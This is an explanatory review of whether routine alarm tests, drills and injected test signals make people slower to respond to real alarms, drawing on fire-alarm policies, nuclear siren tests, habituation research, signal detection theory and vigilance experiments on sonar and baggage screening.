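# Do routine alarm tests and drills on a running system make people slower to respond to real alarms?

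## What counts as an alarm test, and what it might change in the responder

An alarm test deliberately activates all or part of a warning system when there is no hazard. Fire services, power companies, hospitals and airports run these tests while the system is in normal use, so the people who would respond to a real emergency often hear or see them. Anyone who schedules tests has to judge whether this exposure makes people slower or less willing to respond to real alarms, and safety bodies have taken opposite views.

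The most familiar case is the weekly fire-alarm test. At the University of Surrey, the alarms sound every Tuesday, usually in the morning, in one or two short blasts. Residents need not leave during the test, but they must leave if the alarm sounds continuously for more than twenty seconds. Anyone who follows that rule will stay put for the first twenty seconds of a real fire alarm on a Tuesday morning. The university chose that short delay. The worry is that a year of tests will also have an unintended effect, making residents wait longer than twenty seconds, even when the alarm sounds at other times.

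The person running the test sees more of it than the other people in the building. Under Loughborough University's *Weekly Fire Alarm Test Guidance*, the tester rings the security office, sets off the alarm from a manual call point (the wall box people press in a fire) and aims to silence it within ten seconds. Before resetting the alarm, the tester checks that the fire doors have closed, the lifts have returned to the right floor and the vibrating pagers for deaf occupants have gone off. The university holds the test in working hours, when people are normally in the building. They hear about ten seconds of noise, do nothing, and don't learn how they would have managed in a fire.

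### Why test a system that people rely on

A failed alarm often gives no sign of it. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the standard reasoning for testing. Some failures are obvious at once because they shut the plant down unnecessarily. Others leave the system appearing to work but unable to do so when needed, and the chance that one has already happened grows until a test reveals it.

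Suppose such a failure occurs on average once in ten years. With a yearly test that catches every one, each failure stays hidden for about six months, and the alarm is out of action roughly 5 per cent of the time. With a weekly test, the figure is about 0.1 per cent. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described a hidden failure at the Salem plant, where operators had worked for about 90 minutes without knowing that they had lost every overhead alarm in the control room. Testing does not catch everything, however. HSE points out that testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder uses it up, and that engineers cannot test some components in the usual way while the process is running.

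The equipment is only part of an alarm system. HSE's *Functional safety* defines alarm systems by their purpose of notifying an operator that a process is leaving its normal range so that the operator can correct it. Sounding the horn shows that the notice goes out, but not whether anyone will act on it, and some kinds of test don't involve the operator's response at all.

### The kinds of test

A test signal is one that someone produces on purpose, without a real hazard, while the system is in normal use. A drill is a rehearsal in which people carry out some or all of the emergency response.

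The mildest test is a silent equipment check. Duke Energy's *Did you hear that siren?* (2013) describes one for the sirens around the company's nuclear stations in the United States, in which engineers send a radio signal and confirm that the system receives it. People living nearby don't know it is happening. Duke Energy also runs a "low growl" test, which makes a brief sound, and a full-volume test that lasts several minutes.

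The full-volume version is an announced audible test, so responders know about it beforehand and can ignore it. For the Harris plant in North Carolina, the Town of Apex's *Harris Plant Siren Testing* lists four dates in 2026, all on Wednesdays. Three of the soundings last between 5 and 30 seconds. The October one can last three minutes, as long as a single sounding in a real emergency, so residents can tell the two apart only by checking the calendar or local radio. The announcement helps only people who received it, and a new resident who missed it has to work out what the siren means. Duke Energy advises anyone unsure to turn on a local radio or television station.

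An expected alarm is one that the crew knows will sound because of testing, maintenance or planned work. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for future nuclear plant inspectors, sets out typical control-room rules. Whoever is running the job tells the crew which alarm to expect. When it sounds, the operator silences it, tells the supervisor that it was expected, checks that no other alarm has come in at the same time, and acknowledges it. Later alarms from the same job require no communication. For an unexpected alarm, the operator works through a written procedure and compares other instruments to establish whether the alarm is valid, even if it has already cleared.

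A blind test is one that the responder cannot tell from a real event when it happens, and so has to treat as real. One example is threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real baggage, and the airport screener has to catch them along with any real ones. Similarly, under the City of Saskatoon's 2012 guideline *Fire Drills*, the fire service and building managers may keep a drill secret from the company that monitors the alarms remotely, to see how it handles the signal. The city's own dispatchers know in advance.

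People have to do more in a drill than in an alarm test. *Drill*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, defines a drill as a supervised exercise in a single response procedure, with instant feedback against set standards. Some drills are very small. Eskom's *Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2024), for South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, includes a call-in drill, which is a pager or text-message test for the standby team outside working hours. In what Saskatoon calls a silent drill, staff carry out their procedures for a simulated or described fire without an alarm sounding. The residents at Surrey, by contrast, hear the alarm but don't practise a response.

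People must respond in both announced and unannounced drills, but in an unannounced drill they don't know whether there is a fire. The University of Wisconsin System wants every drill announced because, it says, surprise drills "cause passivity to future alarms", but it offers no evidence for this. It also tells people to treat any unannounced alarm as an actual fire. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, expects fire drills to be unannounced and held at unexpected times. The fire code text in the State of New Jersey's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness* also requires drills at unexpected times, to simulate the unusual conditions of a fire. Saskatoon suggests announced drills for residential blocks and unannounced drills for hospitals, where most employees have fire duties that need to be assessed.

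Many sites use the same bell for tests, drills and fires, and their rules for telling them apart vary. Tufts University's *Fire Alarms* requires occupants to evacuate during unannounced drills, but lets them stay during a system test if a notice, usually posted a day ahead, has warned them. SUNY Plattsburgh's *Fire Alarm Evacuation Policy* requires occupants to leave whenever the alarm sounds, including during tests. The Plattsburgh rule causes more interruptions, but occupants gain nothing by guessing that an alarm is only a test.

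### Noticing a signal and acting on an alarm

When people disagree about test signals, often some are thinking about noticing something faint and rare, while others are thinking about acting on an alarm that nobody could miss.

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long watch. Systematic research on it began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers were hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more of the blips on their screens as the watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance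 decrement.

People have no trouble hearing a fire bell, but they may finish an email before getting up.

A test could plausibly help with one job and harm the other. A radar observer may see nothing for hours, and an inserted blip can motivate the observer to keep looking and show again what a blip looks like. An office worker who hears a bell every week already knows the sound, and each bell without a fire is more evidence that bells can be ignored. Good results from tests on radar screens or baggage X-rays therefore may not apply to sirens. Some work involves both jobs. For example, a control-room operator who silences an expected alarm must also notice whether a second one has lit up beside it.

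### What studies measure

Studies of noticing usually report the share of real signals that people catch (the detection rate). Studies of acting report the share of alarms that people respond to correctly (the response rate) or the time from the start of the alarm to the first required action (the delay). Some also record how much of the delay people spend checking, for instance by looking at another instrument.

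Some of the delay from checking an alarm reflects correct behaviour. The NRC manual instructs operators to verify an unexpected alarm against other instruments, and Duke Energy tells residents who are unsure about an alarm to check the radio. Checking becomes a problem when the hazard moves faster than the check, or when people start checking an alarm they used to act on directly, even though it is no less reliable than before.

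Detection rates can mislead too. A screener who stops every bag will catch every bomb, and will also close the airport. To deal with this, researchers use signal detection theory, which Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research for the American research organisation MITRE, sets out in terms of four outcomes:

| | Person reports a signal | Person reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
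| **A real signal is present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No real signal is present** | False report | Correct rejection |

Gawron, like most authors, calls the lower-left cell a false alarm. The term "false report" distinguishes the person's mistake from a false alarm in the everyday sense, where the equipment sounds when there is no hazard and nobody intended a test.

From the rates of hits and false reports, researchers calculate two quantities. Sensitivity, or d′, is how well a person tells real signals from other events. The response threshold, or β, is how much evidence the person wants before responding. A high threshold produces many misses and few false reports, and a low one does the reverse. The theory also gives the best threshold for a given situation:

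best β = (probability of no signal ÷ probability of a signal) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false report) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence must be with a signal present than without one before the observer responds. If one event in a hundred is real and all four outcomes matter equally, the best threshold is 99, and the observer should not respond to most doubtful cases. If hits and misses matter 99 times as much as false alarms and correct rejections, the best threshold falls to 1, and the observer should respond whenever the evidence is more likely with a signal than without one.

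A person who responds to fewer signals may therefore have become worse at recognising them or may want more evidence before responding. If false reports fall along with hits, the threshold has probably risen, but if only hits fall, sensitivity has dropped. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the vigilance decrement is often a rise in the threshold, and losses of sensitivity seem confined to very demanding tasks with signals that are hard to make out. This is not settled, since Gawron also cites a 1974 proposal that the decrement is a loss of sensitivity.

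The same reasoning applies to a fire bell if we treat the fire, rather than the bell, as the signal. The bell is then one piece of evidence of a fire, and someone with a high threshold waits for more, such as smoke, before responding.

### How repeated alarms could weaken a response

Desensitisation is any lasting drop in the speed or likelihood of response caused by repeated exposure to alarms. Researchers and safety officials who worry about it have at least three processes in mind.

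Habituation is the weakening of a reaction to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. The sound of the alarm gradually startles people less, regardless of what they think about the alarm.

Distrust is a learned judgement that an alarm is usually wrong. The person gives the alarm less weight and responds more slowly or less often, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The Fire Protection Association's *How to test a fire alarm* warns, for example, that frequent false alarms make staff complacent.

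Misattribution means taking a real alarm for a test, a drill or a known fault. Someone can trust the alarm and still believe it is only a scheduled test. The NRC manual describes a version involving nuisance alarms, which sound repeatedly and distract operators without calling for useful action. While one is sounding, operators tend to assume that it also explains any new alarm. Labeling tests more clearly might prevent misattribution but do nothing about habituation.

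A test's design probably determines which of these processes it encourages, if any. The features that matter most in the research are whether people can tell that it is a test, whether they have to respond, and whether they get feedback on whether they caught or missed the signal. The weekly fire bell is labelled as a test, requires no action and gives the occupants no feedback. A picture of a gun in an X-ray image has no label, requires a decision and can be followed by immediate feedback. Because the two tests differ in all three features, comparing them cannot show which feature causes any difference in how people respond. Gawron's list of remedies for the vigilance decrement includes introducing false signals, which Gawron calls "akin to crying wolf", telling watchkeepers how many signals they missed, and showing them sample signals from time to time.

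## What theories of learning and decision predict

Gawron mentions two views of false signals, as a remedy and as crying wolf, and theory supports both. Habituation and distrust give reason to expect tests to weaken the response to a real alarm, but research on expectancy and practice suggests that some tests will strengthen it.

### Habituation

Habituation looks much the same in worms, rats and people, and researchers broadly agree on how to describe it. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes ten standard properties from a 2009 list by Catharine Rankin and colleagues. These properties come largely from studies of simple reactions such as startle, so applying them to people who hear a siren takes some extrapolation.

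A reaction declines with repetition, often steeply at first, until it levels off. The first few tests should therefore cause most of the decline. Brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) showed a large drop in the visual areas' response to a computer security warning after only the second exposure. Later tests can still delay the reaction's recovery, even after it has levelled off.

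If the stimulus stops, the reaction recovers at least partly, but it declines faster after several rounds of repetition and recovery. If a college suspends its bell tests every summer, students should be more alert to the bell in autumn than before the break, but this alertness should fade sooner each year.

Responses decline faster and further when a stimulus is frequent than when it is infrequent. In *Habituation of the Light-Startle Response of Orange Head Cockroaches (Eublaberus posticus)*, groups of 20 cockroaches received three flashes of light at intervals ranging from five minutes to about a day. The longer the interval, the less their startle declined, and when the flashes were a day apart they did not seem to habituate at all. If people responded the same way, a weekly bell would do little harm, while a control-room alarm that maintenance sets off thirty times in a shift would do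 a lot. But an experiment with three flashes can't show what a year of tests would do.

A theory by the psychologist Allan Wagner suggests that widely spaced tests could also weaken people's reactions to alarms. Wagner proposed that a stimulus stays in short-term memory for a while, and that repeating it during that time has less effect. People also come to associate the stimulus with their surroundings, so being there leads them to expect it and react less when it comes. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, explain that longer gaps give this association more time to form, so the weakened reaction, called habituation, should last longer. On this theory, people would react more strongly to each of 52 tests spread over a year than to each of 52 tests in one day, but their reactions would stay weakened for longer afterward.

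The predictions for loudness conflict in a similar way. Reactions to weak stimuli decline faster, and reactions to very intense ones may not decline noticeably. Loud sounds can even sensitise people, so that they startle more the next time, according to *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment*. This favours testing a siren at full volume over Duke Energy's "low growl". But when Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated Wagner's theory on a computer, the response to the strong stimulus had declined more by the next session, because that stimulus had formed a stronger association with the surroundings. A quiet test may therefore weaken the response more a few minutes later, while a loud test may weaken it more the following week.

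The more similar two stimuli are, the more habituation to one carries over to the other. A test that uses a different tone from the real alarm should therefore leave most of the reaction to the real alarm intact. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested the visual equivalent with 600 people, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. One group saw a security warning after the first picture, and a second group saw it after the fifteenth, having already dismissed 14 routine notices. When the warning looked much like the notices, about 46 per cent of the second group clicked through it, against 25 per cent of the first. There was no significant increase for two warnings that looked quite different from the notices.

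An unfamiliar stimulus can also revive the reaction to a familiar one, which suggests playing a new chime or spoken message before a real alarm. This effect weakens with repetition too, so the chime or message would have to be used rarely.

Wagner's theory predicts that habituation will stay partly tied to the situation where it developed. That would favour tests at a fixed time, since people might tune out the Tuesday bell but still react to the same bell on a Thursday. Dissegna and colleagues review mixed evidence. In one study, people learned to ignore a distracting flash over a background such as a countryside scene. The next day they still ignored it over the same scene, but it distracted them again over an industrial one. Two studies of skin conductance, a measure of arousal, found no such effect, and neither did studies of startle in rats and mice. Startle is probably the closest of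 these reactions to what people feel when a siren goes off. The experiments also varied scenery, lighting, smells and the like rather than the day of the week.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides the best human evidence on lasting habituation. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded phone apps from a special app store, with instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording through the microphone at any time. With a standard warning, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87 to 55 per cent. With a warning that kept changing its appearance, it fell only to 76 per cent. Students also did better after at least a day without warnings.

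Students who installed a risky app came to no harm, so some of them may have come to distrust the warnings. However, changing the warnings' appearance helped even though it told students nothing about the risk, which suggests that habituation caused part of the decline.

Researchers also disagree about why habituation happens, which matters for tests that people have to respond to. In Wagner's theory, people react less to a stimulus because they expect it. Geoffrey Hall and Gabriel Rodríguez propose that people react less because nothing follows the stimulus. If they are right, a test that leads to an evacuation or feedback should cause less habituation than a bell that just stops. Under Wagner's theory, people could still habituate to such a test if they had learned to expect it.

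### The chance that an alarm is real

People may also ignore alarms for perfectly good reasons. Suppose that a building has r real alarms, f false alarms and t unlabelled tests a year, all of which sound the same. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

p = r ÷ (r + f + t)

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, use the same ratio but leave out tests. They stress that the ratio depends on how rare the hazard is as well as on how accurate the detector is. A detector that goes off wrongly in 0.06 per cent of the hours in a year gives about five false alarms. If there is one fire a year, five out of six alarms will be false.

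Let c be the loss that responding causes, L the loss it prevents if the hazard is real, and p the probability that the hazard is real. Responding prevents an average loss of pL, so it is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, or when p is greater than c/L. This is a simple version of the threshold formula in signal detection theory, for someone who has already heard the alarm.

The table uses one real alarm, five false alarms and either 12 or 52 tests a year. To justify a response, the avoided loss must exceed the burden of responding by at least the factor in the last column.

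| Tests | Chance that an alarm is real | Respond if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 6 × c |
| Monthly, unlabelled | 5.6% | 18 × c |
| Weekly, unlabelled | 1.7% | 58 × c |
| Weekly in a known ten-minute window: alarm outside it | 16.7% | 6 × c |
| Weekly in a known ten-minute window: alarm inside it | about 0.002% | about 52,000 × c |

If leaving the office costs a worker the equivalent of £1,000 and avoids a loss of £40,000 in a fire, the worker should respond to an alarm when the chance of a fire is above 2.5 per cent when it sounds. More than 34 unlabelled tests a year push the chance below that level, so weekly tests would do so and monthly tests would not.

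The formula also shows why labelling tests should come before other improvements. If the building halves its false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent when people can recognise the tests. When they can't, it rises from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent, too small a change to notice.

A worker who follows this rule responds to every alarm or to none, although in practice people often respond to roughly the share of alarms that they believe are real. The choice is also rarely between leaving and staying. As Manzey and colleagues point out, people can often check an alarm against other information first. Imagine that a check costs £100 of the worker's time and that, in a real fire, the delay adds £10,000 of damage. The average cost of each choice is then:

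| Situation | Leave at once | Check first | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, or an alarm outside the window | £1,000 | £1,933 | £6,667 |
| Weekly unlabelled tests | £1,000 | £290 | £690 |
| An alarm inside the window | £1,000 | £100 | £1 |

The worker's best choice is to leave at once in the first case, check in the second, and ignore the alarm in the third. So where checking is easy, we should expect unlabelled tests to make people slower to leave rather than stop them from leaving.

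### Fixed times and blind tests

Testing alarms at a known time each week protects people's trust in alarms at other times, but they will ignore a real alarm that sounds during the test window. A ten-minute window takes up about 0.1 per cent of the week, so if real alarms are equally likely at any time, about one in 1,000 will fall inside it. With one real alarm a year, that would happen about once in a thousand years. This risk is small compared with the benefit of keeping people responsive to all the other alarms.

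People will ignore more real alarms if they remember the test window only roughly. A University of Surrey resident who treats the whole of Tuesday morning, say four hours, as test time will ignore about one real alarm in 42. Real alarms may also be more common during the window, for example if testing takes place while builders are at work, and this would raise the share ignored.

Limiting how long tests last can recover much of this loss. At Surrey, a bell that sounds continuously for more than twenty seconds is not a test, even on a Tuesday morning. The chance that it is real then returns to about 16.7 per cent, provided that false alarms also last that long. People still have to wait twenty seconds to rule out a test.

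Blind tests leave no period when people can safely ignore the alarm, but they lower the chance that each alarm is real. This need not weaken the response if there is a penalty for missing a test. Let m be the cost to the responder of failing one. Responding is then worthwhile when:

(rL + tm) ÷ (r + f + t) > c

The office worker in the earlier example faces 52 blind tests and has no way to check. If failing a test carries no penalty, the average benefit of responding is £690, which is less than the £1,000 cost. The worker should respond once the penalty is above about £350. If it is £1,000 or more, responding stays worthwhile however many tests the building adds. A test can therefore act as a false alarm for a resident who loses nothing by ignoring it, but still be worth catching for an airport screener whose supervisor sees every miss.

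The formula assumes that people weigh penalties as carefully as probabilities, and the evidence for this is mixed. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes a 1966 experiment by Levine in which the penalties for misses and false reports affected how far watchkeepers' thresholds rose. In a 1971 experiment by Williges, watchkeepers knew how common signals were. Their thresholds depended on that frequency, and the payoffs had no significant effect.

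### Expectancy

A watchkeeper who expects few signals needs a lot of evidence before reporting one. People do miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Test signals can change that expectation. If 10 of 1,000 baggage images contain a real weapon, and misses and false reports matter equally, the screener should report an image only when what they see is at least 99 times (990 ÷ 10) as likely with a weapon as without one. If software adds 90 test images that look just like real weapons, that threshold falls to 9.9 (990 ÷ 100). The screener should then report many more doubtful images, which would catch more real weapons but also produce more false reports. The threshold falls even though real weapons are no more common, because the screener can't tell them from the test images.

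Gawron describes a "vicious circle" that test signals might interrupt. Watchkeepers judge how common signals are partly by how often they report one. If they become more cautious about reporting, they miss faint signals, conclude that signals are rarer than they thought, and become more cautious still. Test signals give them more signals to report, and feedback about the test signals they miss corrects the impression that there was nothing to see.

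Reece tested the idea in two ways, by making real signals more frequent during a watch and by keeping their frequency constant while adding more and more artificial ones. Both methods kept the threshold from rising and reduced the usual decline in performance.

Stopping frequent tests could also cause problems. According to one theory that Gawron reviews, new operators' performance declines so quickly during a watch because they saw many signals in a short time in training and expect the same rate in real work, where signals are rarer. Lowering the signal rate in training reduced the problem. Similarly, a screener used to frequent test images could become unusually reluctant to report a threat during a week when the software is switched off.

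Test signals also take up attention. In a 1979 experiment that Gawron cites, irrelevant signals greatly slowed people's detection of real ones. Gawron also cites a 1996 review by Warm, Dember and Hancock, who found that watchkeeping is demanding and frustrating rather than understimulating. This undermines the idea that test signals help by relieving boredom, but the argument from expectancy doesn't depend on boredom.

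Expectancy explains little about how people respond to a fire bell, because everyone hears the bell. They are unsure whether there is a fire, and testing the bell doesn't make fires more common.

### Practice

People get better at the actions they perform. At SUNY Plattsburgh, where occupants must leave whenever the alarm sounds, every test gives them practice in leaving the building, while residents at Surrey practise staying put. Operators who follow the NRC manual's routine for expected alarms practise both silencing the expected alarm and checking for others, but if they start to skip the check, they practise only the silencing.

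Reinforcement is the process by which a rewarding consequence makes people repeat an action. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, point out that repeating a reward should strengthen the behaviour that produces it, whereas habituation should weaken the reaction to a repeated stimulus. Both could happen during an alarm test, with the noise bothering the operator less each time and the quiet that follows rewarding the operator for pressing the silence button.

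Practice may explain some of the results that Vance, Eargle and colleagues attribute to habituation. They acknowledge that participants might have responded faster because they had learned where to click. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports that habituation to routine notices carries over less to warnings that look different or require a different kind of action. A control room could apply this by having operators silence expected alarms with a different button from the one they use for unexpected alarms.

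Rewards can lose their effect too. Lloyd and colleagues argue that this happens quickly with mild rewards such as praise, so the same "well done" after every test image may soon stop motivating a screener.

Drills give the fullest practice, and they are usually rare enough to reduce trust in alarms only slightly. In a year with one real alarm and five false ones, adding four unannounced drills lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 16.7 to 10 per cent. Announced drills don't lower that chance, but people who know a drill is coming get no practice in deciding whether to leave.

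### Where the predictions differ

Pausing the tests would help to separate habituation from distrust. Habituation should fade with time alone, but distrust should last until people learn that the tests have stopped or that an alarm was real, so a credible announcement could remove it in a day. Randomly changing the sound of every alarm would also help, since it should reduce habituation without giving people a reason to trust the alarm more.

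| Kind of test | Habituation | Distrust | Expectancy | Practice | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent equipment check | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | None |
| Announced bell at a fixed time, no action required | Weaker reaction, perhaps mainly at test time | Trust survives outside the window and vanishes inside it | Little effect | Trains staying put | Whether the harm spreads beyond the window |
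| Unlabelled bell, no action required | Weaker reaction | Large loss of trust | Little effect | Trains waiting | None: no theory predicts a benefit |
| Expected alarm that the operator silences | Rapid decline if frequent | Little effect on unexpected alarms | Little effect | Trains silencing, plus any check the rules require | Whether the harm spreads to unexpected alarms |
| Blind test signal with a required response and feedback | Some decline, perhaps less because feedback follows | Loss of trust unless missing a test has a cost | Lower threshold, more signals caught | Trains detection and response | Whether more tests help or harm |
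| Announced drill | Slight decline | No effect | Little effect | Trains the response but not the decision | Whether practice outweighs habituation |
| Unannounced drill | Slight decline | Small loss of trust | Little effect | Trains the decision and the response | Whether practice outweighs the loss of trust |

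## Experiments that add test signals to a watch

Blind test signals with feedback could in theory help watchkeepers or harm them. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested which happens by adding artificial signals to long monitoring tasks and counting how many real signals people catch.

R. T. Wilkinson's *Artificial "Signals" as an Aid to an Inspection Task* (1964) reports the best-known experiment. People listened to tones against white noise for an hour a day and had to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. Each hour contained eight real signals. Everyone did three sessions with only those eight and two with 40 artificial signals added. The groups differed in the kind of artificial signal they heard and in how much feedback they got.

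| Added signals | Feedback | Real signals caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | None | 47% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Reduced | 72% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Full | 90% |
| 40, of a different length | Full | 62% |

When the added signals were identical to the real ones and people got full feedback, they caught about seven of the eight real signals, up from about three. The added signals alone raised detection by 7 percentage points, and full feedback raised it by another 43. Wilkinson didn't test feedback without added signals, so we can't tell how much feedback alone would have helped. This hardly matters on a real watch, where feedback is possible only on planted signals because nobody knows which real ones the watchkeeper has missed.

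In the sessions with added signals, only one signal in six was real, the same proportion as in the earlier example of an office with one fire and five false alarms a year. But the office worker loses time by leaving the building for nothing, while Wilkinson's listeners lost nothing by reporting an artificial signal. With feedback, they also learned that they had been right to report it.

They also made more false reports when there were added signals. According to Reece, this pointed to a lower response threshold. (Reece ranks the signals of a different length above the identical ones, but Wilkinson's figures show the reverse.)

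Murrell (1975), in *A Reappraisal of Artificial Signals as an Aid to a Visual Monitoring Task*, disputed the value of artificial signals. When detections and false reports rise together, there is good reason for doubt, because a lower threshold for reporting would alone produce both, and an employer might lower it with an instruction. *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam, 2007) describes a 1967 sonar experiment in which Colquhoun tried this. People caught substantially more targets when told to report anything that resembled one than when told to report only what they were certain of.

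### Sonar watches

Sonar operators have an especially hard watch. On ships and submarines it typically lasts 8 to 12 hours, according to Arrabito and colleagues, and days or weeks can pass without a target. Operators also usually get no feedback.

In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) ran four experiments in which they added artificial targets to a simulated watch and gave people feedback. People detected targets markedly faster in all four experiments, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on.

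Some of the experiments used four-hour watches, and injecting test signals helped even when signals came only once an hour. In a longer experiment, people stood a four-hour watch on four consecutive nights, with four signals an hour. Those who got injected signals did not get worse during the watch, while the comparison group got worse between the first hour and the fourth.

Mackie and colleagues also looked at why people improved. Their response threshold fell, as it had for Wilkinson's listeners, but their detection efficiency also rose, and they spent significantly more time looking at the search display. This partly answers the doubt about artificial signals, since people who had only become readier to say yes would not need to look longer. The researchers also showed that the higher signal rate could not explain all of the benefit.

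False reports rose modestly, and people quickly recognised most of them as mistakes and said so. Mackie and colleagues judged the increase acceptable in exchange for finding targets sooner. That seems reasonable for sonar, where an operator can keep watching a doubtful trace and withdraw the report. It would be less so if the first report triggered a weapon launch or an evacuation.

A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators using prototype displays of an advanced sonar system. The sonar work is therefore stronger evidence than most laboratory studies, whose participants are usually students doing an unfamiliar task. But the experiment was a simulation, and in 2007 Arrabito and colleagues wrote that the usefulness of such techniques in real operations had yet to be determined.

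Researchers have also used injected signals to measure performance on a live watch. In 1995, Pigeau and colleagues added simulated aircraft to the real air picture monitored by North American air defence operators, who were looking for aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Detection declined over the shift only for people working from midnight to seven in the morning. But if injected signals help keep people alert, this method will understate how much detection declines on a shift without them.

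### How similar and how many

The added signals seem to work better when they resemble the real ones. At Saint Mary's University in Canada, 82 students did a two-hour monitoring task in which 2 per cent of events were real signals. The experimenters added artificial signals, either identical to the real ones or distinctly different, at a rate of 8 per cent. The machine gave some students immediate feedback. Students caught significantly more real signals when the artificial ones were identical to them.

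This agrees with Wilkinson's results on similarity, but the role of feedback was less clear. Feedback mainly affected the number of false reports, rather than the average number of real signals caught. Its effect on how far detection fell during the session did depend on the type of signal. The experimenters concluded that immediate feedback and closely matching signals can both improve detection.

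Reece's experiments at McMaster University suggest that added signals can help even when people get no feedback and don't respond to them. Students watched for a horizontal line slightly longer than the usual 3 centimetres. One group saw only real signals, four every quarter of an hour. Another group also saw eight artificial signals in the second half of the hour. These were lines 2 millimetres longer than the real signal, and the students had to not respond to them. Detection fell significantly in the first group but not in the second.

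The students rarely responded to the artificial lines by mistake, but to avoid doing so they had to look closely at each one, which may have kept them attentive. An artificial signal that people can dismiss at a glance might not have the same effect.

The evidence is fairly weak. Each group had ten students, and Reece tested for a decline within each group but not for differences between groups. In a separate experiment with tones, groups of only four students did 90-minute sessions on five consecutive days. Over the first three days, detection held steady when the number of real signals rose from four to ten per quarter of an hour, but fell in the groups with a constant number. By the fourth and fifth days, detection no longer fell in the constant groups either. If practice has the same effect on experienced watchkeepers, they may gain less from test signals than students do.

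Reece cites a 1965 experiment by Budin in which a few dummy signals helped keep performance stable, but a large number made the decline worse. Nobody seems to have established the best rate, and it probably varies with the task.

It can also be hard to make artificial signals convincing. In a 2012 experiment by Donald, 73 people watched 90 minutes of security-camera footage from an industrial plant that had artificial incidents edited into it. The incidents seemed to improve attention, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. One possible reason is that human behaviour is harder to fake than a tone or a line.

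### Why people miss rare targets

In a visual search task, people examine one picture at a time and decide whether it contains a target. Unlike a tone, the picture often stays in front of them until they answer, but they still miss many more targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect drew attention in 2005, when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50 to 1 per cent. Misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later studies have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

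*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two decisions that explain much of why searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. They raise their response threshold, as watchkeepers do, and they may also stop looking sooner. Someone who stops too soon may never look at the target, so telling them to report anything suspicious would not help.

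Habit and inattention may also contribute. After pressing "absent" hundreds of times in a row, people can get into a rhythm and press it before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of pictures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

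Researchers have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, with little success. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference, and neither did showing the picture in two halves. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect. People found more targets overall when researchers filmed them at work, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

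The effect did disappear when the instructions told people to pick out whatever looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether one was present. But this produces a suspect in every picture, and when other researchers then asked whether the suspect really was a target, people again missed the rare ones. Payment may be more practical, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect.

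### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a method that resembles adding test signals. People searched images of baggage for guns and knives, which were rare, and got no feedback. Partway through, the researchers inserted a short burst of images in which half the bags contained a weapon, and told people after each one whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the rare weapons, even though the burst had shown different weapons.

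Becker and colleagues repeated this in a simpler form and compared it with scattering the test images among the real ones. Their 102 students looked for a T among 12 items, the rest shaped like an L. Each student searched 250 real images, 10 per cent of which contained a T, both with and without the test images. For about half the students, the test images came in a burst of 50, half of which contained a T. The others got 50 scattered test images, all containing a T. After each test image, the student got a message saying whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T.

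Both methods raised the share of real targets that students found by about the same amount. False reports stayed under 2.2 per cent in every condition. Students also took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a picture had no target (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), which suggests they searched more thoroughly. Scattering test images avoids taking people off their real work for a long stretch and lets a supervisor see when someone's performance dips. Airports already do this with threat image projection.

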